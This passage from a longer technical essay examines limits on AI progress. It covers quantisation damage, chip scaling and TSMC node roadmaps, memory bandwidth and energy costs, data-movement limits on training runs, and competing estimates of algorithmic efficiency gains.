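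Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects, with models of up to 32 billion parameters trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, the damage from four-bit quantisation rose early in training, then stayed roughly constant over some ten trillion tokens while the learning rate was held constant. It rose sharply as the learning rate fell. By then the model had been trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter, a higher ratio than for the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

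They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on different amounts of data, from 12 billion to 100 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate at the end of each run. Quantisation damaged all the versions about equally. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with its original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, the damage again grew with the amount of data. When they kept the rate constant until a short drop at the end, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in the 160-million-parameter one.

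Quantisation may do more damage after the learning rate falls because the model settles into a narrower valley of the loss, where small changes to the weights, such as rounding, do more harm. Higher learning rates and averaging several checkpoints both reduced the damage. After three-bit quantisation, an averaged model did at least as well as the models whose learning rate had dropped, although it was worse at full precision.

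This is good evidence against the idea that more data must eventually ruin quantisation, at least at four bits. Data may still have some effect, since the damage rose slightly in the small model even at a constant rate.

### The information limit

Rounding works because many slightly different sets of weights give nearly the same answers, so a program can pick one that is easy to store. A model that used its parameters fully would leave much less choice. Compression also has a hard limit, because *N* weights of *b* bits each can be set in only 2^(bN) ways and so can hold at most *bN* bits of information. If a 70-billion-parameter model had learned 140 billion bits, no method could keep all of them in less than 17.5 GB, or two bits per weight.

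None of these studies measured how much information a large model holds, so it is uncertain where this limit lies. Small models suffer greater losses, as one would expect if they have less spare capacity. Training in low precision does not remove the limit. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) separates the loss caused by reduced capacity from the loss caused by less accurate training updates. More training reduces part of the second loss but does not restore the missing capacity.

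Better packing of ternary weights can save almost no more space. Georganas and colleagues found that up to 51.5% of the weights in their models were zero. Their storage format uses one bit to mark whether a weight is zero, and a second bit for the sign if it isn't. With a share *z* of zeros, this takes 2 − *z* bits per weight on average, or 1.485 for the model with the most zeros. If the weights are independent, the theoretical minimum for that model is less than 0.001 bits per weight lower.

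### How much is left after four bits

The next table compares the memory a 70-billion-parameter model would need if every weight used a smaller format with what it would need in MXFP4, a common four-bit format. The figures include the scale factors.

| Format | Bits per weight | Memory | Saving over four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit (MXFP4) | 4.25 | 37 GB | – |
| Two-bit | 2.125 | 19 GB | 2.0× |
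| Ternary, five weights per byte | 1.75 | 15 GB | 2.4× |
| Ternary, best case of Georganas and colleagues | 1.61 | 14 GB | 2.6× |
| One-bit | 1.125 | 10 GB | 3.8× |

Going from 16 bits to MXFP4 reduced weight storage by a factor of 3.8. Ternary weights would reduce it by another factor of 2.4, if developers could make them work as well as four-bit ones. Repeating the earlier gain would require one-bit weights.

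The speedup depends on how much of the time is spent reading weights, which is most of it for a very large model with one user. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer cite a three-bit kernel that made a 175-billion-parameter model up to 4.46 times as fast, with 5.33 times fewer bits. In such cases, ternary weights could come close to the full 2.4× speedup.

Smaller models gain much less. Lian and colleagues measured a speed-up of only 1.2 to 1.4 times per token from a widely used four-bit kernel, with batches of up to 16. Even a speed-up of 1.4 times implies that reading weights took only about 39% of the original running time. If everything else takes as long as before, moving from four bits to ternary would make the model just 9% faster. Unpacking the weights can also become the bottleneck. Georganas and colleagues' compact format made inference up to 1.27 times as fast as existing ternary code on a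 GPU, but brought no benefit on an eight-core computer with plenty of memory bandwidth.

On a busy server, arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, so quantising only the weights may not speed up a step at all, but it does free memory. On an 80 GB GPU, replacing a 37 GB model with a 15 GB one increases the space for caches from 43 GB to 65 GB, enough for about 1.5 times as many users with texts of the same length.

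A one-time gain of a factor of 2.4 still matters a lot where memory is the bottleneck. Memory bandwidth per dollar has grown by only about 8% a year, and at that rate hardware would take more than eleven years to provide the same gain.

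## Moore's law: transistors, memory and energy

Number formats can be halved in size only a few more times, so lasting hardware gains would have to come mostly from better manufacturing. People usually discuss this as Moore's law, a name they use for at least four different trends that slowed at different times.

### Density, cost, energy and speed

*Transistor density*, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is still rising, though far more slowly than it once did.

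*Cost per transistor* was part of the original law, because Gordon Moore wrote in 1965 about the chip with the lowest cost per component. By this standard, the law may have ended long ago. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, using a consultancy's data, dates the last fall in cost per transistor to 2011 and the 28 nm node. But according to estimates in *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the cost more than halved between the 16 nm and 5 nm nodes and then almost stopped falling. Chip makers rarely publish the prices that would show which account is right.

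*Energy per operation* fell quickly for decades because of *Dennard scaling*. Switching a transistor takes an energy of roughly CV², where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, or how much charge the transistor and its wires hold per volt. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by 30%, the energy per switch falls to 0.7³, or 34%. The smaller transistor can also switch about 1.4 times as often, so it uses about half as much power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip is faster but gives off no more heat.

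This stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. In an ideal device at room temperature, each 60-millivolt reduction in the voltage at which it switches on raises this leakage about tenfold. If the voltage stays the same while the dimensions shrink by 30%, the energy per switch falls only to 70% of its previous value. A chip with twice as many transistors then uses 1.4 times as much power, even at the same clock speed.

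Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to Asterisk. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that power had become the limit on the speed of a single processor, and predicted that chips with many slower cores would reach a power limit of their own within a few years. Efficiency did keep improving, but more slowly. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite a doubling of operations per joule every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years since. (CMOS is the standard technology for making digital chips.)

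Despite this, the performance of machine learning chips kept growing fast, mainly through changes in design and number formats. Better manufacturing contributed a factor of only 2.5 to the thousandfold gain that Dally analysed.

### The newest nodes

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's data-centre chips, began volume production at its N2 node in the last quarter of 2025, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*. In April 2026, TSMC (2026) presented its plans up to 2029. The table combines TSMC's figures with those in *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). N2P is an improved version of N2.

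| New node | Compared with | Density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | 1.07–1.10× | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 1.02–1.03× (logic only) | 3–4% higher | 8–10% lower | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 1.2× (logic only: 1.23×) | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | 1.06× (logic only) | – | – | 2029 |
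| A12 | A16 | – | – | – | 2029 |

A chip designer can choose the higher speed or the lower power, but cannot have both in full.

Logic density should rise about 1.3-fold in the three and a half years from N2 to A13, whereas doubling every two years would have raised it about 3.5-fold. The power savings of 25% to 30% are more useful for AI, since heat limits how fast a chip can run, but they are still modest for a step that takes more than two years.

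TSMC now plans a new node for phones and similar devices every year and one for AI and other heavy computing every two years. The AI nodes, A16 and A12, supply power through the back of the chip. This leaves more room for signal wires on the front but makes the chip more expensive. TSMC has not published figures for A12, but Tom's Hardware expects it to improve on A16 by about as much as A14 improves on N2.

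Chip makers print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. A newer type, High-NA EUV, has optics that can print finer lines. Intel plans to use it for its 14A node from 2027 or 2028. TSMC has no plans to use it for any node through 2029, and its deputy co-chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, called the technology "very, very expensive". TSMC could therefore still improve its printing by adopting High-NA later. Paolo Gargini, who chairs an industry body that plans chip progress, predicts that printing with light will reach its limits around 2029, according to Asterisk.

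### Cost per transistor across two nodes

The cost of a transistor depends on the price of a wafer and the area each transistor takes up. *Defying Moore* gives both relative to the 12 nm node. The fourth column below is their product, and the last is the article's own estimate of the cost per transistor.

| Node | Wafer price | Area | Price × area | Published transistor cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
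| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Between 5 nm and 3 nm, the price of a wafer rose 24% and the area per transistor fell 36%. Together, these changes should have made a transistor 21% cheaper (1.24 × 0.64 = 0.79), but the published estimate shows a fall of only 4%. One likely reason is that real chips contain memory cells and analog circuits, which shrink less than logic.

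By the same calculation, A14, which fits 1.2 times as many transistors on a wafer as N2, will lower the cost per transistor only if the wafer price rises by less than 20%. If the price rises by 24% again, each transistor will cost 3% more. For A16, the wafer price can rise by only 7% to 10% over N2P before transistors become more expensive. Customers may still want these nodes for their lower power, even if the transistors are no cheaper.

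### Why bigger packages do not make transistors cheaper

A lithography machine can print only a limited area at once, called the reticle limit. The H100's 814-square-millimetre die is already close to this limit. To put more transistors in one product, chip makers join several dies in a package. TSMC's current packages cover the area of 5.5 reticles. The company plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory. For 2029, it plans a 40-reticle system that takes up much of a wafer.

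A package with ten B200 dies would have five times the B200's peak speed but also five times its silicon, so peak speed per dollar would be about the same before counting the extra packaging cost, which would lower it.

Splitting a chip into smaller dies saves money because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. Suppose a wafer has an average of one random defect per ten square centimetres. The chance that a die has no defects is e^(−area/10), which is 45% for a die of eight square centimetres and 67% for one of four. Using the smaller dies, the same wafer provides about 1.5 times as much working silicon. Del Sozzo and colleagues mention this benefit, but NVIDIA gets little of it with the B200, whose two dies are full-sized.

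Large packages shorten the connections between dies, which saves time and energy. TSMC also plans to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit area between the dies as in its N2 version. Stacking doubles the number of transistors per square millimetre of the package, but the manufacturer still has to process both dies, and heat from one has to escape through or around the other.

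### The research effort behind each doubling

In the terms set out at the start, density growth first showed one kind of diminishing returns, a rising cost per step. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this by comparing the growth in the number of transistors on a chip with the research behind it:

**research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers**

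The effective number of researchers is companies' spending on research and development divided by the average wage of a highly educated worker. A laboratory that spends $10 million when that wage is $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment. Dividing by the wage avoids counting higher pay as an increase in research effort.

Their earlier working paper, with the same title, describes the data, which cover 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers. From 1971, the number of transistors on a chip grew at a roughly constant 35% a year, doubling every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold by 2014, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The effort needed to maintain the growth in transistors doubled about every ten years.

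The factor of 18 depends on which spending counts. It is 8 if each company's spending counts only in proportion to its share of patents in semiconductors, and 26 on a broader definition. For Intel alone it is 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so this figure mostly reflects the company's growth. The main risk in the study is that it omits some early research by companies that no longer exist, which would exaggerate the rise. Ideas borrowed from other fields would have the opposite effect, because they make the industry's own research look more productive than it was.

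Bloom and colleagues' data end in 2014, before density growth slowed to its present rate. Each new process node now costs more and adds less density than before. Between N2 and A14, logic density grows by only about 7% to 9% a year. If the industry spends at least as much effort now as it did in 2014, research productivity has fallen roughly fourfold or more since then. This comparison is rough because Bloom and colleagues counted transistors per chip, not per square millimetre.

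### Why memory lags behind

Smaller transistors help less if memory does not improve with them. *Defying Moore* models a chip design that moves from 12 nm to 3 nm with the same die size and the same memory bandwidth. For a language model, arithmetic takes 64% of the original running time, memory transfers 26% and various delays 10%. Denser and faster transistors speed up the arithmetic 14.5 times and cut the delays by a factor of about 2.6:

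**speed-up = 1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9**

Three steps of Moore's law would traditionally have given a factor of eight. After these steps, memory transfers take up about three-quarters of the running time, so a fourth step would achieve very little by itself.

Designers can attach faster memory to a chip made on any node, but the memory on the processor itself is SRAM, whose cells have shrunk much less than logic in recent nodes. SRAM is fast but typically uses six transistors for each bit. One reader of the Tom's Hardware article recalled that people declared SRAM scaling dead in 2022, and inferred from TSMC's figures that A14 should make SRAM at least 1.13 times as dense. The inference is possible in principle, because TSMC's density figure assumes a chip with 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, but it depends on rounding. If the 1.2× for the whole chip were really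 1.15×, and analog circuits shrank as much as logic, SRAM would not have shrunk at all.

The main memory is DRAM, which sits on separate chips and stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect, so it is hard to shrink. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. Asterisk cites data showing that peak DRAM bandwidth rose 30-fold in 20 years, while processors' FLOP/s rose 90,000-fold.

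High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows this gap because its stacks have far more wires to the processor than ordinary memory has, but it is expensive. In 2023, Asterisk gave a price of $120 per gigabyte for the most advanced HBM and about $3 for ordinary DRAM. At $120, the H100's 80 GB would cost $9,600, almost a third of the GPU's selling price. The $120 price seems high for a customer of NVIDIA's size, but even a quarter of it would be ten times the price of ordinary DRAM.

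Heat also limits how tall the stacks can be. A warm capacitor loses its charge faster, so the memory has to refresh it more often, which produces more heat. According to Asterisk in 2023, going beyond 12 layers might not be feasible. Samsung's prediction of 1,000 layers by 2030 concerns flash storage, which is much too slow to replace HBM.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 speed per unit of memory bandwidth grew by 30% a year in each year's top GPU. A program therefore had to do twice as many operations per byte every 2.6 years to keep the arithmetic units busy. The latest generation broke this trend. The B200 needs about 280 FLOP per byte, slightly fewer than the H100, because its two-die package has room for more memory, with eight stacks, or four per die. TSMC's 14-reticle package would have only two stacks per die, so each stack would have to be twice as fast to keep the same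 bandwidth per die.

Supply is also a problem. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* named HBM and advanced packaging as the constraints on AI chip production, and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has since warned of a severe memory shortage. The same few companies make HBM and ordinary DRAM, so strong demand for one can raise the price of both.

Slow memory need not hold back training as much as it does inference, because large training batches prevent memory traffic from growing in step with computation. Asterisk assumed otherwise when it calculated that, if memory transfers already took 40% of training time and could at most double, training computation could grow only threefold by 2030 and GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. OpenAI released a model with that name in August 2025, though the name does not prove how much computation went into it.

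### The energy of moving data

Moving data also uses far more energy than calculating with it. Ho and colleagues collected the estimates below, which are converted here from bits to bytes.

| Action | Energy (pJ) | FP16 operations for the same energy |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 operation | 0.15 | 1 |
| Moving a byte across a chip | 4.8 | 32 |
| Reading a byte from DRAM | 40 | about 270 |
| Sending a byte to another chip | 8–80 | about 50–530 |

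A chip running a model with ten billion parameters at two bytes each has to read 20 billion bytes to produce a token for a single user. The reading takes 0.8 joules and the arithmetic takes 0.003 joules. The two energies are equal if about 270 users share each reading of the weights. The H100 needs a batch of about 300 for reading and arithmetic to take equal time, so a server that keeps its arithmetic units busy also avoids most of the energy wasted on reading weights.

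Smaller transistors do little to reduce the energy that wires use. The capacitance of a wire is about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and Ho and colleagues found no meaningful change in industry figures between 2007 and 2022. At 0.7 volts, charging one centimetre of wire takes about one picojoule, more than six times the energy used by an FP16 operation. A new node makes the transistors at each end of the wire more efficient, but the wire uses the same energy unless designers shorten it or lower the voltage.

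This supports Dettmers's general point that moving information sets the limit. However, his claim that the resources needed grow with the square of the distance is too strong for energy, which grows in proportion to the wire's length. The delay in a plain wire does grow with the square of its length, because resistance and capacitance both increase with length. Engineers largely avoid this by placing amplifiers along long wires.

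### How communication limits training runs

In a large training run, data also have to move between thousands of chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated how large a run can be if it must finish within three months. They simplified the model to a stack of matrix multiplications, then searched for the best way to divide the work among chips. Chips can split up the examples, the layers, the matrices inside a layer or the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and each split requires a different pattern of communication.

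One analysis found that, with 2024 technology, utilisation starts to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP and runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are impossible. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives slightly higher figures of 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The largest known run at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The lower limit comes from bandwidth. As more chips share a run, each gets a smaller piece of every matrix. Halving the sides of square matrices cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them by a factor of eight but the data only by a factor of four, so eventually the chips spend more time moving numbers than multiplying them. A faster chip can make this worse. The H100's largest efficient run is smaller than the A100's because its memory and links improved less than its arithmetic speed.

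The upper limit comes from latency, and a short calculation shows where it lies:

1. Each layer of the network has two matrix multiplications, and the chips have to exchange results after each one, in both the forward and backward pass. With 120 layers and 9 microseconds per exchange, one training step takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 = 4,320 microseconds.
2. Three months contain about 7.8 million seconds, enough for 1.8 billion such steps.
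3. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on at most 7.2 quadrillion tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, that is enough for a model with 360 trillion parameters.
5. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run takes 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Lower latency would raise this limit, but more chips would not, because the steps have to happen one after another. If exchanges took a tenth of the time, the model could have ten times as many parameters and train on ten times as many tokens, so the limit would rise a hundredfold. TSMC says its new in-package optical connections cut latency tenfold compared with optical modules that plug into the circuit board. But they reduce only one part of the delay, and Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think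 better connections might raise the limits by at most a factor of a hundred.

Changes to training could raise them further. With larger batches, meaning more tokens in each step, a run would need fewer steps. Beyond a critical batch size, extra tokens add little to what the model learns in a step, but this size grows as models improve. Epoch AI's main calculation assumes that batch size can grow with the cube root of the number of parameters. If it grows at the faster rate from a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, utilisation starts to fall only at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a hundred times the threshold in the main calculation. Wider networks with fewer layers would also help, though researchers have published little on how much performance they would lose.

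In 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years. If training compute grows four to five times a year from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, getting there would take closer to four years, or until about 2028. A three-month run of that size would need about 6.5 million H100s at 40% utilisation, so developers may run out of money or electricity before they reach it.

### Physical ceilings on efficiency and speed

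Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a conventional chip could ever become. They added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

**energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²**

*Q* is the minimum energy of one reliable switch, and *N* is the number of switches per operation, which the paper also uses as the number of wires. *C* is the capacitance per metre of wire, *L* the average length of a wire and *V* the voltage. None of these has a precisely known limit, so the paper gives each a wide range for an ideal chip doing four-bit arithmetic.

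| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

If every parameter is set to the geometric midpoint of its range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which gives about 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew thousands of random combinations of values and got an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their average is lower because in most draws either the transistors or the wires use much more energy than the other and account for most of the total.

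To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one. The ceiling is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². Their summary for Epoch AI gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. Designs outside their definition of a conventional chip could exceed the ceiling. These include optical and analog processors, chips that calculate inside their memory, and *reversible* computers, which recover most of the energy of each switch instead of losing it as heat.

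A factor of 207 is less than eight doublings, so at one doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach the ceiling about 21 years after the H100, in the early 2040s. Recent progress at fixed precision has been slower. The B300 of 2025 does about 2,250 trillion FP16 operations per second at 1,100 watts, only 1.45 times as many per joule as the H100 of 2022. At that rate, the ceiling is decades away, and the difficulty of each improvement will limit efficiency long before physics does.

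The ceiling would also limit how cheap computation can become. Ho and colleagues estimate that running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. If chips cost a tenth as much but were no more energy-efficient, electricity would make up half the total cost, so further cuts in chip prices could at most halve that total.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates a limit on speed instead of efficiency. It fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and finds that transistor size and the number of cores explain nearly all the progress. The model then extends both trends to their limits. Transistors can shrink to between about 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The number of cores is limited by the fewest transistors that can make up a useful core, which has been about 600,000 so far. The median dates for reaching the two limits are 2030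 and 2033. The model predicts that GPU speed will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32.

These dates deserve less weight than the energy estimate. The model uses the node name as the size of a transistor, but Ho and colleagues put the spacing between transistor gates at the 3 nm node at 48 nanometres. They cite an industry roadmap in which the spacing is still 38 nanometres in 2037. Shrinking could therefore stall for practical reasons long before transistors approach the size of an atom. The predicted ceiling also leaves out tensor cores and stacked chips, so it does not apply to the arithmetic that matters most for AI.

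### Room on the roadmap, and alternatives to it

Some forecasters think there is much more room for improvement. Epoch AI cites a 2021 analysis by the technology writer Veedrac that argued transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well chip makers can stack dies. It also cites Cotra (2020), who expected the price of computation to fall about a million-fold from its 2020 level before levelling off, helped by specialised designs and cheaper production. The industry's own 2022 roadmap was less optimistic, projecting that feature sizes would shrink more slowly and level off around 2028.

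TSMC plans to keep increasing transistor density until at least 2029, but at the pace from N2 to A13, a 20-fold gain would take about 40 years. Veedrac's figures therefore depend mainly on stacking, which adds transistors without making them much cheaper.

Better chip designs could make up for some of the slowdown. *Defying Moore* describes a proposed AI chip, Galileo, which leaves out circuits that deep learning does not need. In simulations, Galileo at 12 nm outperformed NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which are made with more advanced 7 nm and 5 nm processes. This approach requires no new physics, but designers can remove unnecessary circuits only once.

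Other proposals would replace the transistor. Asterisk describes an experimental optical switch from IBM that works 1,000 times as fast as an ordinary transistor, and one from the University of Arizona that is a million times as fast. However, the channels that guide light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide, so an optical processor could not fit nearly as many switches on a chip. Memristors, which can do analog arithmetic where the data are stored, can be much smaller, and laboratories have made some only about one nanometre across. These are demonstrations of single components, and a useful processor needs billions that work reliably together. Asterisk estimates a possible gain of 5 to 1,000 times but warns that it might never happen.

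Optical technology is further along for moving data than for doing arithmetic. TSMC planned to start production in 2026 of connections that put an optical engine inside the chip package, and says they use half as much power as plug-in ones. They reduce the energy needed to move data, which new process nodes hardly improve.

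## The rising cost of algorithmic progress

Better training methods can make up for slow chips. By most estimates, algorithmic efficiency improves several-fold a year, far faster than the 41% a year for FP16 speed per dollar. But the estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and some of the measured gain may come from using more computation rather than new ideas.

### Comparing two models

The simplest way to measure efficiency is to find two models with the same score. If the first took C₁ FLOP to train and the second, released *t* years later, took C₂, then

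**gain per year = (C₁ / C₂)^(1/t)**

A fivefold saving over one year is a gain of 5× a year, and the same saving over two years is 2.2× a year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a real example of this going badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about equally well, but OpenAI trained it with roughly a fifth of the compute. With *t* = 1/12, the formula gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, per year. More likely, one company used its chips more efficiently than the other all along.

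The result also depends on the target score, as it did for AlexNet. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* explains that new algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because an old method can reach it with a little more compute. The old method might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard target.

Researchers fit trends to many models to measure two kinds of algorithmic progress. *Catch-up* progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level of performance that some model has already reached. *Frontier* progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best model a given amount of compute can produce. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because the older and newer models both exist. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it.

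### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts, scored by how well each model predicted the next token. Their formula for the prediction error, or loss, is

**L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β**

Here N_eff and D_eff are the effective numbers of parameters and training tokens. To represent better methods, both grow exponentially with the calendar year, even when the model size and amount of text are fixed. Training compute depends on the product of the two, so their growth rates add up to the growth rate of efficiency. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about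 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×.

The formula falsely treats every developer as equally efficient at a given date. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the effects of compute and methods can easily be confused in a statistical fit. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, an objection that Epoch AI calls potentially devastating.

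Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

**capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b**

The slope *k* measures how much a model gains from more compute when the methods stay the same, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Estimating *k* requires several models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

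The result is very sensitive to the slope, *k*. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Closing that gap with GPT-4's methods alone would take about 190 times as much compute using the slope from Llama 2 (0.20), or about 6,300 times as much using the slope from Llama 3.1 (0.12). With the smaller slope, better methods must account for more of the improvement, so the estimated gain from them rises from 4× to 20× a year. The full range across the three families is 1× to 50×.

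The highest of the main estimates is for catch-up progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the team plotted the least compute any model had used to reach that score over time, and fitted a line. The annual fall in compute ranged from 2.1× at a score of 50 to 30,000× at a score of 45. The median was 16×, and a weighted average of the slopes was 57×, which the title rounds up to 60×.

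Each of these lines passes through two to eight models, so a single model can matter a lot. In the comments on the full post, one reader blamed the high result on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people think used compute inefficiently. Without them, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the reader withdrew the claim. The same reader raised two objections that are harder to answer, that developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more at inference.

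| Estimate | Models | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Text prediction, before any later training | about 3× | 1.8–6× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Recent benchmarked models | Capability across 38 benchmarks | about 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI (2025) | 2023–2025 | Catching up to an existing score | 16× or 60× | 2–200× |

MIRI's range belongs to its overall guess for the following year, which is 20×.

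Much of the disagreement comes from *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% of the compute used to train its teacher. Compute figures for the small model usually leave out the teacher's training, which makes distillation look like a huge gain in efficiency. Distillation helps companies that are catching up, but a company building the most capable model has no better model to learn from. MIRI's figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast the best models can improve on a fixed budget.

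### Better data or better algorithms

Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic progress raises efficiency about 10× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, even though the two are built in broadly similar ways.

Better training data could explain part of this. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Llama 2, trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Qwen3, trained on large amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure old forum posts, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

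In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to only 3.7 times the compute.

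Together, the two brought 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. That is well below the product of their separate gains, 12 × 3.7 = 44×, so the gains overlapped. It is also about half the usual 3× a year, though the experiments left out synthetic data and improvements that matter only in large models. Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same crawl of the web, and filtering a fixed stock of text can't keep producing gains. Large models may also need careful filtering less than small ones do.

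### Why most of the gain appears only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stream of inventions could have improved algorithms by 3× a year. In a series of *ablation* experiments, they replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes were worth less than 2×. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move to transformers from the older LSTM design, gives 21.7×, but the combined gain was only 7.9×.

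They then added estimates from other studies for improvements they had not tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76×. Ho and colleagues' trend implies 22,000×, which leaves a factor of about 290 unaccounted for.

Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation by training models of different sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so most of it doesn't appear in small experiments.

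The other improvement of this kind was a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended that developers put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The older rule did little harm in small runs but wasted more and more compute as budgets grew.

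The table gives the extrapolation to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives each gain's share of the total number of doublings.

| Change | Gain | Grows with scale? | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | Yes | 72% |
| Better split between parameters and tokens | 3.7× | Yes | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | No | 12% |
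| Total | about 3,360× | | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the doublings. In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be about 20×, less than the 32× that a doubling every two years would produce over a decade.

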